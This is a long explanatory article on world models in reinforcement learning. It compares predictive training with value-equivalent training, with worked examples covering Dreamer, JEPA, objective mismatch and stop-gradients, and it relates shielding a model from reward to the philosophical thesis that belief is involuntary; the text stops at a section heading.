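# Predictive and Value-Equivalent World Models in Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Separate Training Can Stand In for Involuntary Belief

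## How an agent learns a model, and what it means that belief is involuntary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers call the program an agent and the world it acts on the environment. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Some agents learn only which actions lead to high reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, which predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation, and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

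Researchers disagree about what a world model should learn. A predictive model learns to predict what happens next, whatever the task. A value-equivalent model has to be right only where a mistake would change the agent's estimates of future reward. The choice affects how well the agent performs and how much reward influences the part of the agent that represents the facts.

Many philosophers hold that people cannot believe something simply because believing it would benefit them, a thesis called doxastic involuntarism. Engineers can train an artificial agent so that reward never changes its world model, or changes it only in certain ways. Whether this protects the agent in the way that involuntary belief may protect a person depends on details of both the engineering and the philosophy.

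### States, rewards and values

A cleaning robot, for example, might have two states, being at the dock and being in the hall. At the dock it has two actions, wait and go. If it waits, it gets a reward of 1 and stays at the dock. If it goes, it gets no reward, and half the time it reaches the hall; the other half, the door is shut and it stays at the dock. In the hall it can only clean, which brings a reward of 10 and returns it to the dock.

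The standard name for a set-up like this is a Markov decision process (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent can see which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. "Always wait" and "always go" are two policies for the robot, and comparing them means adding up rewards that arrive at different times. Each reward is first multiplied by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The total is called the return. In Murphy's illustration, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to get the reward sooner. The robot's discount factor will be 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short.

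The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it sticks to its policy, and the value function is the list of these values for all states. For "always wait", the value of the dock is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which comes to 2. For "always go" the sum is messier, because the robot may or may not get through the door. The way round this is the Bellman update, which revises a state's value to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

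V(dock) ← 0 + 0.5 × [0.5 × V(hall) + 0.5 × V(dock)]

V(hall) ← 10 + 0.5 × V(dock)

Start with both values at zero and apply the two updates together, over and over:

| Round | V(dock) | V(hall) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.125 | 11.25 |
| limit | 4 | 12 |

In the first round, the dock's value doesn't change because its neighbour's value is still zero. In the second round, the hall's reward raises the dock's value. The process settles at the values 4 and 12, because putting them into the right-hand sides gives the same values back. The discount factor guarantees that the largest error at least halves in every round. At the dock, going is worth 4 and waiting is worth 2, so the robot should go.

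### World models and planning

Those updates relied on knowing that the door is open half the time and that cleaning gives a reward of 10, but a real agent is not given these facts. A world model is the agent's learned substitute for such facts. In the simplest case, it stores the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and a separate reward model stores the expected rewards.

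Errors in the model can directly change the robot's behaviour. If the model puts the chance of an open door at *p*, then "always go" appears to be worth 20*p*/(2 + *p*) at the dock. This is 4 at the true probability of 0.5. At 0.1 it is about 0.95, less than the 2 that waiting brings, so a robot with that estimate stays at the dock. It never tries the door again, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. An estimate of 0.8 is wrong by nearly as much but still leads to the right action, because going appears better than waiting whenever *p* is above two ninths.

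Murphy distinguishes two ways of using a model. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates possible futures from its current state, scores each one, takes the first step of the best one, and then plans again. In background planning, the agent runs imaginary episodes inside the model and trains its policy on them, much as it would on real experience, so it can later act without searching. Both methods are attractive because they can reduce the amount of real experience the agent needs. Agents that learned Atari video games without a model needed millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes.

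Real agents usually get camera images or other raw observations rather than labels such as "dock" or "hall". They compress these observations into a latent state, an internal vector of numbers that represents the situation, and the world model forecasts the next latent state instead of the next room. Murphy describes an agent's internal states as reflecting its beliefs about the environment. In this sense, an artificial agent's latent state holds its beliefs about the current situation, and its world model holds its beliefs about what would happen next.

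### Losses, gradients and the stop-gradient operator

A model's parameters are the numbers that training can change. A large neural network may have billions of them, but for now the robot's model has just one, the estimate *p*.

Training needs a loss, a formula that scores how wrong an output was. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the robot gets through the door. If success counts as 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The derivative of the loss with respect to *p* is the rate at which the loss would change if *p* rose slightly, and here it is −1.4. The derivative is negative, so a slightly higher *p* would have given a lower loss. Training therefore raises *p*, and with a step size of 0.1 it goes to 0.44. If the door had been shut, the derivative would have been +0.6 and *p* would have dropped to 0.24. Over many attempts, the upward and downward steps balance when *p* is around 0.5, the true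 frequency. A model with many parameters has one derivative for each, and the list of them is the gradient.

Software computes gradients automatically by tracing back through the calculation that produced the loss. Programmers can use the stop-gradient operator to make the trace skip part of that calculation. In JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, the operator returns its input unchanged, but automatic differentiation treats that input as a constant. TensorFlow, another widely used library, has an equivalent operator, *tf.raw_ops.StopGradient*.

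For example, let *y* = *a* × *b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. The output is 6, the derivative with respect to *a* is 3, and the derivative with respect to *b* is 2. If *b* is wrapped in a stop-gradient, the output and the derivative with respect to *a* stay the same, but the derivative with respect to *b* becomes 0. Suppose the loss is (*y* − 10)². Without the stop-gradient, one gradient descent step with a step size of 0.01 raises *a* to 2.24 and *b* to 3.16. With it, *a* still rises to 2.24, but *b* stays at 3.

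The output still depends on *b* as much as before, and the derivative for *a* is 3 only because *b* is 3. The operator only prevents one loss from changing *b*. A different loss can still train it. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* mentions in passing that a programmer may want one loss to affect only some of a network's parameters because another loss trains the rest.

Many uses of stop-gradient don't involve guarding beliefs. A standard one is to hold a value target fixed. Suppose the robot has no world model and learns values directly from experience, a method known as temporal-difference learning. Its current estimates are 2.5 for the dock and 10 for the hall. It moves from the dock to the hall and gets no reward. The target for the dock is the reward plus half the hall's estimated value, which is 5, so the dock's estimate should move up towards 5. But because the target depends on the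 hall's estimate, a plain gradient step on the squared gap would raise the dock's estimate and also lower the hall's, although the robot has learned nothing bad about the hall. Applying stop-gradient to the target prevents this step from changing the hall's estimate.

The naive gradient can differ greatly from the correct update. In a three-parameter example from the JAX documentation, the correct update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2), but the naive gradient gives (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which would move the first parameter in the wrong direction. Murphy describes a related problem in bigger networks, where the target shifts with every update, as a network "chasing its own tail". One remedy is to compute the targets from a frozen older copy of the network. Stop-gradients also have uses that involve no agent, such as a trick in the TensorFlow documentation for keeping large numbers from overflowing. We can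 therefore conclude very little from a stop-gradient in an agent's code until we know which parameters it shields and from which loss.

### Two signals with one name

Reward can enter training in two quite different ways, and the phrase "reward gradient" covers both.

The reward-prediction gradient is the training signal that makes a model's forecasts of reward or value more accurate. Suppose the robot's model has a second parameter, its estimate of the reward for cleaning, which is currently 7. If the robot cleans and receives 10, the squared error is 9, and the gradient pushes the estimate up. If the estimate had been 13, the same experience would have pushed it down. The loss for MuZero, a game-playing agent that learns its own world model, includes the squared difference between the reward it received and the reward its model forecast.

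The return gradient is the training signal that changes parameters to increase total expected reward, with no observed value to match. It usually trains the policy. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between going and waiting, the dock is worth about 3.1. Training on the return gradient makes the robot go more often, until it always goes and the dock is worth 4. The signal can also apply to the world model. When an agent computes its expected return inside its own world model, the result depends on the model's parameters too, so they also have a return gradient unless something blocks it.

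Murphy presents one formulation of model-based learning as a game with separate players for the policy and the model. The policy player adjusts the policy to raise the return inside the current model, and the return gradient updates only the policy. The model player adjusts the model to fit real data.

The claim that "reward gradients" are kept out of a world model can mean either that the return gradient never reaches the model or that no reward signal of any kind does. MuZero's world model is trained to predict rewards, so it could meet the first condition but certainly not the second. "Separation" can describe any arrangement that keeps one or both signals from changing the world model, but the term is useful only when the writer specifies which signals are blocked.

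### Believing at will

*In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism*, a paper critical of the thesis that human belief is involuntary, states the thesis as "It is impossible to form a belief as an intentional action."

The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard to show what this rules out. You and your mining team are trapped in a cave, and a rich eccentric will rescue you if and only if you believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. You have no evidence either way, but you have a strong reason to want the belief. According to the involuntarist, you still cannot adopt it at will, as you could raise your arm if the eccentric had asked for that.

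Involuntarists disagree about how strongly to take the claim that people cannot believe at will. On the weaker view, human psychology prevents it. The philosopher William Alston, the best-known defender of this view, held that adopting a belief at will is "psychologically impossible" (quoted in Kearl 2023, *Epistemic control without voluntarism*). In Perrine's account, Alston also argued that talk of what someone ought to believe is mistaken, because people can have duties only about what they control and they do not control their beliefs.

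The stronger view is that believing at will makes no sense. Its classic source is Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe", in *Problems of the Self* (1973). Williams compares belief with blushing. Most people cannot blush at will, but they merely happen to lack this ability, and one can imagine somebody who has it. David Hume seems to have thought that belief also just happens not to respond to the will. Williams thinks this is a mistake, because beliefs aim at truth. If I could believe things at will, I could believe falsehoods as well as truths, and I would know that I could. Beforehand, it is hard to see how I could regard what I was about to produce as a belief, something that purports to represent reality. Afterwards, I could not, in full awareness, both hold it as true and know that I had simply willed it. So I could never recognise that I had used this power, and Williams doubts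 that anyone could know they had it.

In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Bennett accepts the conclusion that belief is involuntary and says that most philosophers who consider the matter do too. The argument for that conclusion, however, faces objections. Bennett himself invented the difficult case of the Credamites, who can believe things at will and then forget how they came by the belief, so that afterwards it seems to them as truth-directed as any other. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, questions a different step. I can know that I am able to forget things, even though I can never find myself knowing a particular fact that I have forgotten. The handout also replies that forgetting is not an action, and that perhaps we must be able to know our own actions in a way that we need not know our lapses. That reply has some force, but it makes the argument depend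 on a theory of action as well as on the nature of belief.

Williams has a second argument that gets less attention and bears more directly on machines. He imagines a machine that takes in information and puts out statements, and he credits it with "B-states", which fall short of beliefs because the machine cannot choose to lie or keep quiet. But he says even a B-state requires a regular connection from the environment through perception to the machine's output, and a state that could be produced at will would lack that connection. This argument doesn't depend on a premise about self-awareness, so the Credamites are not a counterexample to it. A different objection is that a system that overrode its evidence once in a thousand cases would still have a fairly regular connection.

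The two views have similar practical implications for artificial agents. If Alston is right, involuntariness is a feature of human minds, and a machine has it only if somebody builds it in. Williams's view implies that a world model whose contents depended on what earns reward would not contain beliefs, but an optimizer could still produce such a model, and an agent could still act on it.

### What involuntarists allow

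Nobody in this debate denies that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. Kearl calls such control undeniable, since we can choose to do more research before making up our minds or put a question aside for now. We can also choose what to read, and so what evidence will act on us. In an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, someone who wants to believe that the office lights are on flips the switch. Pascal advised would-be believers to take holy water and have masses said until faith came. Hypnotists and imaginary belief pills also appear in the literature as examples of indirect control.

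The dispute is over direct control of belief, in which believing is itself something one does on purpose. Direct control can take time and involve many steps. As the handout notes, cooking dinner is entirely voluntary even though it takes an hour and many smaller actions. Some philosophers defend direct control, at least in a limited form. Carl Ginet holds that a juror who has heard strong arguments on both sides may simply decide to believe a witness and vote to acquit. This power to break ties would be much smaller than a power to believe against the evidence.

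*In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* raises a harder objection. If "forming a belief" covers every way of coming to have one, the light switch example refutes involuntarism. If it covers only finding one's present evidence convincing by one's present standards, involuntarism may be true, but it doesn't matter to the trapped miners, who only need to have the belief, however they get it. The objection is fair. Involuntarism protects people only to the extent that the indirect routes to belief are difficult, slow or unreliable, which is an empirical question that no definition of belief can settle.

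Williams gives some reason to think the drawbacks are real. He describes a man whose son has almost certainly drowned and who could ask a hypnotist to make him believe otherwise. If the father wants his son to be alive, hypnosis can't help, because it changes nothing about his son. If he only wants relief from misery, the plan is coherent, though Williams thinks it deeply irrational. The plan also tends to grow, because after the hypnotist removes the belief that the son died, the father's other beliefs still imply it, so the hypnotist has to remove those too, and then whatever supports them.

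If the reward from holding a belief could not directly change that belief, an artificial agent would have to raise its reward by acting on the world rather than by making its forecasts more favorable. Its world model would change only in response to evidence, although its actions might still affect which evidence it receives.

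## The case for training the model only to predict

Supporters of predictive models argue that rewards alone give a model little to learn from. In the video game Minecraft, finding a diamond means collecting a sequence of twelve items over an episode of up to 36,000 steps. Almost none of those steps brings a reward, but each brings a new image with thousands of pixels to predict. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) accepted that predicting rewards should in principle be enough, given a large and varied dataset, but expected observations to help when data are limited and rewards are rare. In their tests on simulated control tasks, predicting rewards alone was not enough, and reconstructing the camera image worked best on most tasks.

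A predictive model can also learn from recordings that contain no rewards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a Minecraft model on 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. On one standard measure of image similarity, this gave 85% of the improvement that came from supplying all the actions, and on another it gave all of it.

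A third argument is that a predictive model can serve goals that nobody has chosen yet. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot stops rewarding it for cleaning and starts rewarding it for delivering mail to the hall. The door still opens half the time, so the robot can keep its estimate *p* and relearn only the rewards. In *Precision at Speed* (2026), engineers tested this kind of reuse with three models of a hydraulic excavator, each trained while pursuing a different control objective. They froze the models and ran each one under all three objectives. On ordinary targets, the average error stayed near one centimetre in all nine pairings. All three objectives were ways of following a path, so the result supports reuse only across related goals.

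### The maximum-likelihood loss

Predictive models usually learn by maximum likelihood. Training looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

The index *i* runs over the recorded steps. At each step, *sᵢ* is the state, *aᵢ* is the action and *s′ᵢ* is the state that followed. The term p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to that next state. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An outcome assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Reward does not appear in the loss.

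If the robot finds the door open on five of ten attempts, and the model gives "open" a probability *p* each time, the log-likelihood is 5 log *p* + 5 log(1 − *p*). This is −12.04 at *p* = 0.1 and −7.80 at *p* = 0.3, and it reaches its maximum of −6.93 at *p* = 0.5, the observed frequency. For continuous quantities such as positions or pixel brightness, engineers often use a bell curve of fixed width centered on the forecast. Maximizing likelihood is then the same as minimizing squared error.

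Accuracy also comes with a guarantee of sorts. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the gap between the return a policy would earn inside the model and the return it would earn in the world:

gap ≤ K√ε_m + 2K√ε_π, where K = √2 γR/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. The term ε_m is the model's average error on the data, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The term ε_π is an upper bound on how far the policy has moved from the one that gathered the data. The gap is therefore zero when the model is perfect and the policy is unchanged.

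The guarantee is weak for an imperfect model. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, K is about 14,000. A model error of 0.0001 allows a gap of 140, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is a reason to want accuracy, but an engineer can't use it to judge whether a particular model is accurate enough.

### Dreamer, step by step

Danijar Hafner and various co-workers have developed the Dreamer agents since 2019. The agents use background planning, so the policy learns from imagined episodes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts, a memory *h* of what has happened so far and a code *z* for the current image. Six networks make up the world model:

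| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | previous *h*, *z* and action | current *h* |
| Encoder | *h* and the current image | *z* |
| Dynamics predictor | *h* alone | a forecast of *z* |
| Decoder | *h* and *z* | a reconstruction of the image |
| Reward predictor | *h* and *z* | the reward |
| Continue predictor | *h* and *z* | whether the episode goes on |

The encoder and the dynamics predictor both produce a probability distribution over codes, but only the encoder receives the image. Once the dynamics predictor's forecasts are good, the agent can run the model forward without images. It draws a code from the forecast, picks an action, updates the memory and repeats.

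The full loss is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep, summed over the steps of a recorded sequence:

L_pred = −ln p(image | h, z) − ln p(reward | h, z) − ln p(continue | h, z)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(encoder) ‖ dynamics])

L_rep = max(1, KL[encoder ‖ sg(dynamics)])

The first line is maximum likelihood again, applied to the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The other two lines both measure how far the forecast of the code is from the code itself. In L_dyn, the stop-gradient (sg) holds the encoder fixed, so training moves the forecast towards the code. In L_rep, it holds the dynamics predictor fixed, so training moves the code towards the forecast, with a tenth of the weight. The floor switches both terms off once the divergence falls below 1, to guard against a code that is perfectly predictable but useless because it leaves out everything about the image. Neither stop-gradient blocks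 the gradient from the reward prediction in the first line.

Policy learning starts from the latent states of stored past experience. An actor network chooses actions, and the world model predicts their consequences for 16 steps. The reward predictor supplies the rewards, and a critic network estimates the return beyond the last predicted step. The return gradient then updates the actor while the world model stays fixed. With one configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks, after nine days of training on one graphics processor.

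Standard Dreamer is not a pure case of a predictive model, though, because L_pred includes the reward. The reward-prediction gradient passes back into the encoder and the sequence model, so it shapes the latent states too. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) explicitly states that DreamerV2 optimizes all parts of the world model jointly and that the encoder learns to produce states that help with every prediction, including the reward. Dreamer therefore keeps the return gradient out of its world model but lets the reward-prediction gradient in. Still, in later tests that blocked either the reward signal or the reconstruction signal, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

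Dreamer 4, the 2025 Minecraft agent, is trained in three phases. In the first, the world model learns only from video and actions. In the second, Hafner and colleagues add outputs for actions and rewards and train them together with the shared network, so training on reward prediction also changes the world model. In the third, only the policy and value outputs change.

In the second phase, half of the training sequences come from moments when a player completed a task. The researchers left these out of the video-prediction loss "to avoid optimistic generations", because a model that learned from so many successes could predict success too often. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond after learning only from recordings, without practising in the game. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and a diamond in only 0.7%.

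### Models that learn without any reward

One way to get a purer predictive model is to cut its remaining connection to task reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes Dreamer-style agents that explore using signals they generate themselves. Task rewards can train a detached reward predictor, along with an actor and critic for evaluation, but their gradients don't change the world model or the exploration policy. This separates the model from both task-reward signals during exploration. In tests of how quickly the agents adapt to a task, however, task data and reward do update the model.

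Another approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, has no reward predictor. An encoder turns each image into a vector called an embedding, and a predictor forecasts the next embedding from the current one and an action. The model has no decoder, so it never has to reproduce an image. To set a task, a user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The planner encodes the picture, simulates many action sequences, and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to the picture's. The goal is first used at this stage, after the model has finished learning.

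Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduced the training of such a model to two terms:

loss = ‖forecast embedding − actual embedding‖² + λ × SIGReg

Trained on the first term alone, the encoder can make every forecast perfect by giving every image the same vector, a useless solution called collapse. The second term prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings to spread out in a multidimensional bell curve. The number λ balances the two terms. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

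It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which is built on a large pretrained image encoder. It also beat DINO-WM at Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into a target position, and at moving a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions and clearly better at walking between two rooms, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple world has too little variety to fill the required bell curve.

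Planning without generating images also saves time with larger models. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner from Meta, needs about 16 seconds to choose an action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey. Planning by generating images takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained the largest JEPA predictor so far. It has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15,000 hours of video of twelve kinds of robot, on top of a frozen image encoder. Given a single picture of the finished task as its goal, it succeeded on a real robot arm at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. A policy called π0.5, which learned from demonstrations and takes written instructions, succeeded at 5%, 0% and 53%. The two systems differed in their training and in the kind of instruction they received,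 so the figures allow at best a rough comparison. Still, a model that had learned nothing about reward could carry out tasks on real hardware.

Other recent results suggest that reward-free planning can still improve. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces the distance between embeddings with an estimate of how likely the goal is, given the candidate actions. A real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials with the new score and 60 with the plain distance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organizes its predictions around objects, reached 86.1% success on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for the earlier V-JEPA 2.1.

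### Objective mismatch

The main objection to predictive models is that training them for accuracy does not always lead the agent to good actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

A model that predicts better can lead to a lower return, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose two robots have each found the door open on five of ten attempts, but their training stopped early, leaving one with an estimate of 0.21 and the other with 0.8. The log-likelihoods are −8.98 and −9.16, so the first robot has the better predictive model. But its estimate is just below two ninths, the point above which going looks better than waiting, so it stays at the dock and gets a return of 2. The second robot overestimates the chance that the door is open, goes, and gets 4.

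Lambert and colleagues tested whether neural network models that predict better also earn more reward. They used PETS, an agent that learns to predict the next state and plans by searching over action sequences. Its tasks were cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body runs. They collected 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, then compared the likelihood each model assigned to data with the reward it earned. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data covering the full range of states and actions, they found no clear trend. In a separate cartpole test, reward and predictive accuracy peaked at very different times during training.

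They also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. This proves that a bad model can differ only slightly from a good one and appear just as accurate, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The thousands of ordinarily trained models are better evidence of a practical problem, though they come from only two simulated tasks.

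As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to the data that mattered by multiplying the loss at each point by a factor that shrank exponentially with the point's distance from an expert's trajectory. The cartpole agent then learned more from small datasets, but its results varied more with large ones. When training stayed too close to the expert's path, the agent drifted off it into regions where its model was poor. The researchers acknowledged a larger difficulty, which is that the method requires the best trajectory in advance, which the agent normally has to find.

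Mismatch arises partly because models have limited capacity. A model that predicted everything perfectly would also predict whatever matters to the task, but a smaller one has to make some errors, and the loss determines which. Dreamer, for example, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels. A ball of two by two pixels makes up less than a thousandth of such an image, even if the whole game depends on it. A tree waving in the background might fill a quarter of the image, 256 times as much. If the network can't model both, it may well reduce its loss more by modelling the tree than the ball.

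Errors also accumulate. The standard loss measures error one step at a time, but a planner feeds each forecast back into the model to get the next. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 50-step sequence right only about 61% of the time. The planner makes this worse by choosing the plan with the highest predicted return, which can be high because the model is wrong about that plan.

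*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, a model's predictions can keep improving while the return from planning with it rises and then collapses. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compares agents trained to predict the correct observations with agents trained to predict mismatched ones. The second group predicted much worse but kept a substantial part of the improvement on tasks. Some of the gain that people credit to better world models may therefore come from the extra training itself.

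Some failures are due more to the planner than to the model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, whose models were about equally accurate. Adding the same planning procedure helped TD-MPC2 on nearly all tasks but consistently hurt MR.Q.

### Larger models, longer forecasts and latent targets

If limited capacity causes the trouble, a larger model should reduce it, and the RoboJEPA results support this. Zholus and colleagues trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two largest. Planning success rose as prediction improved. In a simulated object-pushing task, no model succeeded until training had used about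 10²² arithmetic operations. However, the fitted curves also suggest that the models are close to the lowest error they can reach with the present data.

More capacity was not enough when the arm had to go around an obstacle. Smaller models often beat larger ones, and one with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The models had been trained to continue from their own forecasts for only two steps. When Zholus and colleagues repeated the final phase of training with ten steps, performance improved steadily with computation. This is good evidence for multi-step losses, the second reply to the objection, although the new training also used sharper images, which may explain some of the improvement. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) takes the same approach, replacing the one-step likelihood with losses on longer forecasts and keeping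 value functions out of model training.

The third reply is to stop predicting pixels. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) argues that models without reconstruction can use their capacity for changes that matter for control. Several groups have tested the idea by removing Dreamer's decoder. The model in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts features of the image instead. It scored 16.2% on Crafter, a survival game, against 14.5% for DreamerV3, a difference within the noise. Without the feature-prediction term, the score fell to 3.2%, so the agent needed something in place of the pixels. The decoder-free agent in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) did better than its rivals on tasks involving memory and navigation and about as well on standard control tasks.

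Latent prediction, however, can also produce embeddings that are poorly suited to planning. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four variants of LeWorldModel. Simple readouts recovered almost the same information about states and actions from each variant's embeddings, yet success at Push-T ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The planner judges a plan by the distance between its final embedding and the goal, and this distance can rank plans badly even when the embeddings contain all the relevant facts.

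Wang and colleagues improved the distances without using rewards. They first trained the embeddings so that a small network could infer the action taken between two successive embeddings, which raised the success rate from 49.3% to 64.0%. Adding a second network, which predicts a demonstrator's next action from the current embedding and the goal, raised it to 92.7%. Adding this network partly concedes the objection, because although it needs no reward, it learns from demonstrations of progress towards goals, so the model no longer learns only the consequences of actions.

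*D-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar gain on a physical robot. Aligning an existing predictive model with the decisions it had to support raised the success rate on two tasks from 64% to 81%, without changing the planner.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), a group that includes LeCun, write in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* that the ability of JEPA models to support planning "remains limited". They train the embeddings so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, which is the negative of a value function. This significantly improved planning on simple control tasks, but it made the representation depend on value as well as prediction.

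## The case for accuracy only where value depends on it

If a predictive model plans better once its distances resemble values, it may not need to predict anything except value. An agent that plans with value estimates uses its world model to calculate Bellman updates. A model that gets all those updates right serves the agent as well as a perfect one, even if it is wrong about the world, and it may be much smaller. Training such a model would avoid objective mismatch, because the training objective would match the model's use in planning.

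Few researchers would dispute that a model has to capture only "selected properties relevant to its intended purpose", as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) puts it. It is harder to state exactly which properties those are.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise answer. Take a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman update turns *v* into a new function:

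(T_π v)(s) = expected reward in s under π + γ × expected v(next state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and T̃_π is the same calculation with the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy π and every function *v* in those sets. The function *v* can be the true value function of some policy or a rough estimate from the middle of learning.

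Suppose an action leads to state A, worth 2, or state B, worth 4, with equal chance. There is no immediate reward, and the discount factor is 0.5. The correct update is 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) = 1.5. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, C, worth 3, gives the same update, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This model always predicts the wrong next state, but the error does not affect the agent's value estimates.

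Then the value of C drops to 0, perhaps because the agent's owner no longer rewards something that happens there. The correct update is still 1.5, because the action never leads to C, but the model's update is now 0. The model was false throughout, but the error did not show in the update until the value function changed.

This kind of error differs from wishful thinking, because the false model made the action look exactly as good as it was while C was worth 3. But if the value of C had risen to 10 instead of falling, the same model would have given an update of 5 and made the action look far too good. A value-equivalent model has no bias towards good news under the values it was fitted to, but it can become biased that way when those values change.

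### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

A model gives the three states probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, which must sum to one. Its expected value must also be right, so 2*a* + 4*b* + 3*c* = 3. Together these conditions require only that *a* equals *b*. The acceptable models include the true one (0.5, 0.5, 0), the false one (0, 0, 1), and everything between them, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the model must also be right when C is worth 0, then 2*a* + 4*b* = 3, and only the true model satisfies all three conditions.

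In general, adding a policy or a function to the requirements can remove models from the acceptable set but never add any, and it never removes the true model. If the requirements cover all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, so an agent whose network is too small to represent the true model has no acceptable model.

Testing a model on more functions or policies does not always rule out more models. If a model's rewards are correct and it gives the right updates for two functions, it also gives the right update for their sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Similarly, when there are two actions, a model that passes for "always take action 1" and "always take action 2" also passes for any policy that mixes them, because those two policies already test every action in every state.

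Grimm and colleagues put a number on the shrinking. They assume that the rewards are known and ask how many free numbers it takes to pick out one model from the acceptable set, which is the set's dimension. With |S| states, |A| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, they prove that

dimension ≤ |S| × (|S||A| − mk)

"Independent" means, roughly, that no policy or function can be built by combining the others.

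An environment with three states and two actions has six state-action pairs, and testing both actions makes *m* = 2. Each pair has three probabilities, one for each possible next state, for a total of 18. According to the bound, each function removes six of them. Counting by hand gives a smaller answer because the three probabilities in each pair sum to one, so only two are free and the count starts at 12. The first function fixes one of the two in each pair, and the second fixes the other.

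| Functions required | Bound | Count by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is loose because it ignores the constraint that probabilities sum to one. This constraint is equivalent to requiring the correct expected value for one extra function, which equals 1 in every state, and every model meets that requirement automatically. The hand count assumes that no combination of the required functions is constant. If one of two functions is constant, it removes no free numbers, so six remain and the bound is exact.

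If the only policy is "always take action 1", the true model can't be identified, however many functions are used. The bound never falls below 9, and the hand count never falls below 6 because the three pairs with action 2 still have two free probabilities each.

In small problems, a few value functions are enough to determine every transition probability, but in larger ones they leave many undetermined. One of the paper's test environments has 68 states and four actions, so it has 18,224 free transition probabilities. Ten value functions, tested on every action, would still leave up to 15,504 of these undetermined, so a model can be simpler than the real environment.

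### When the most likely model picks the wrong action

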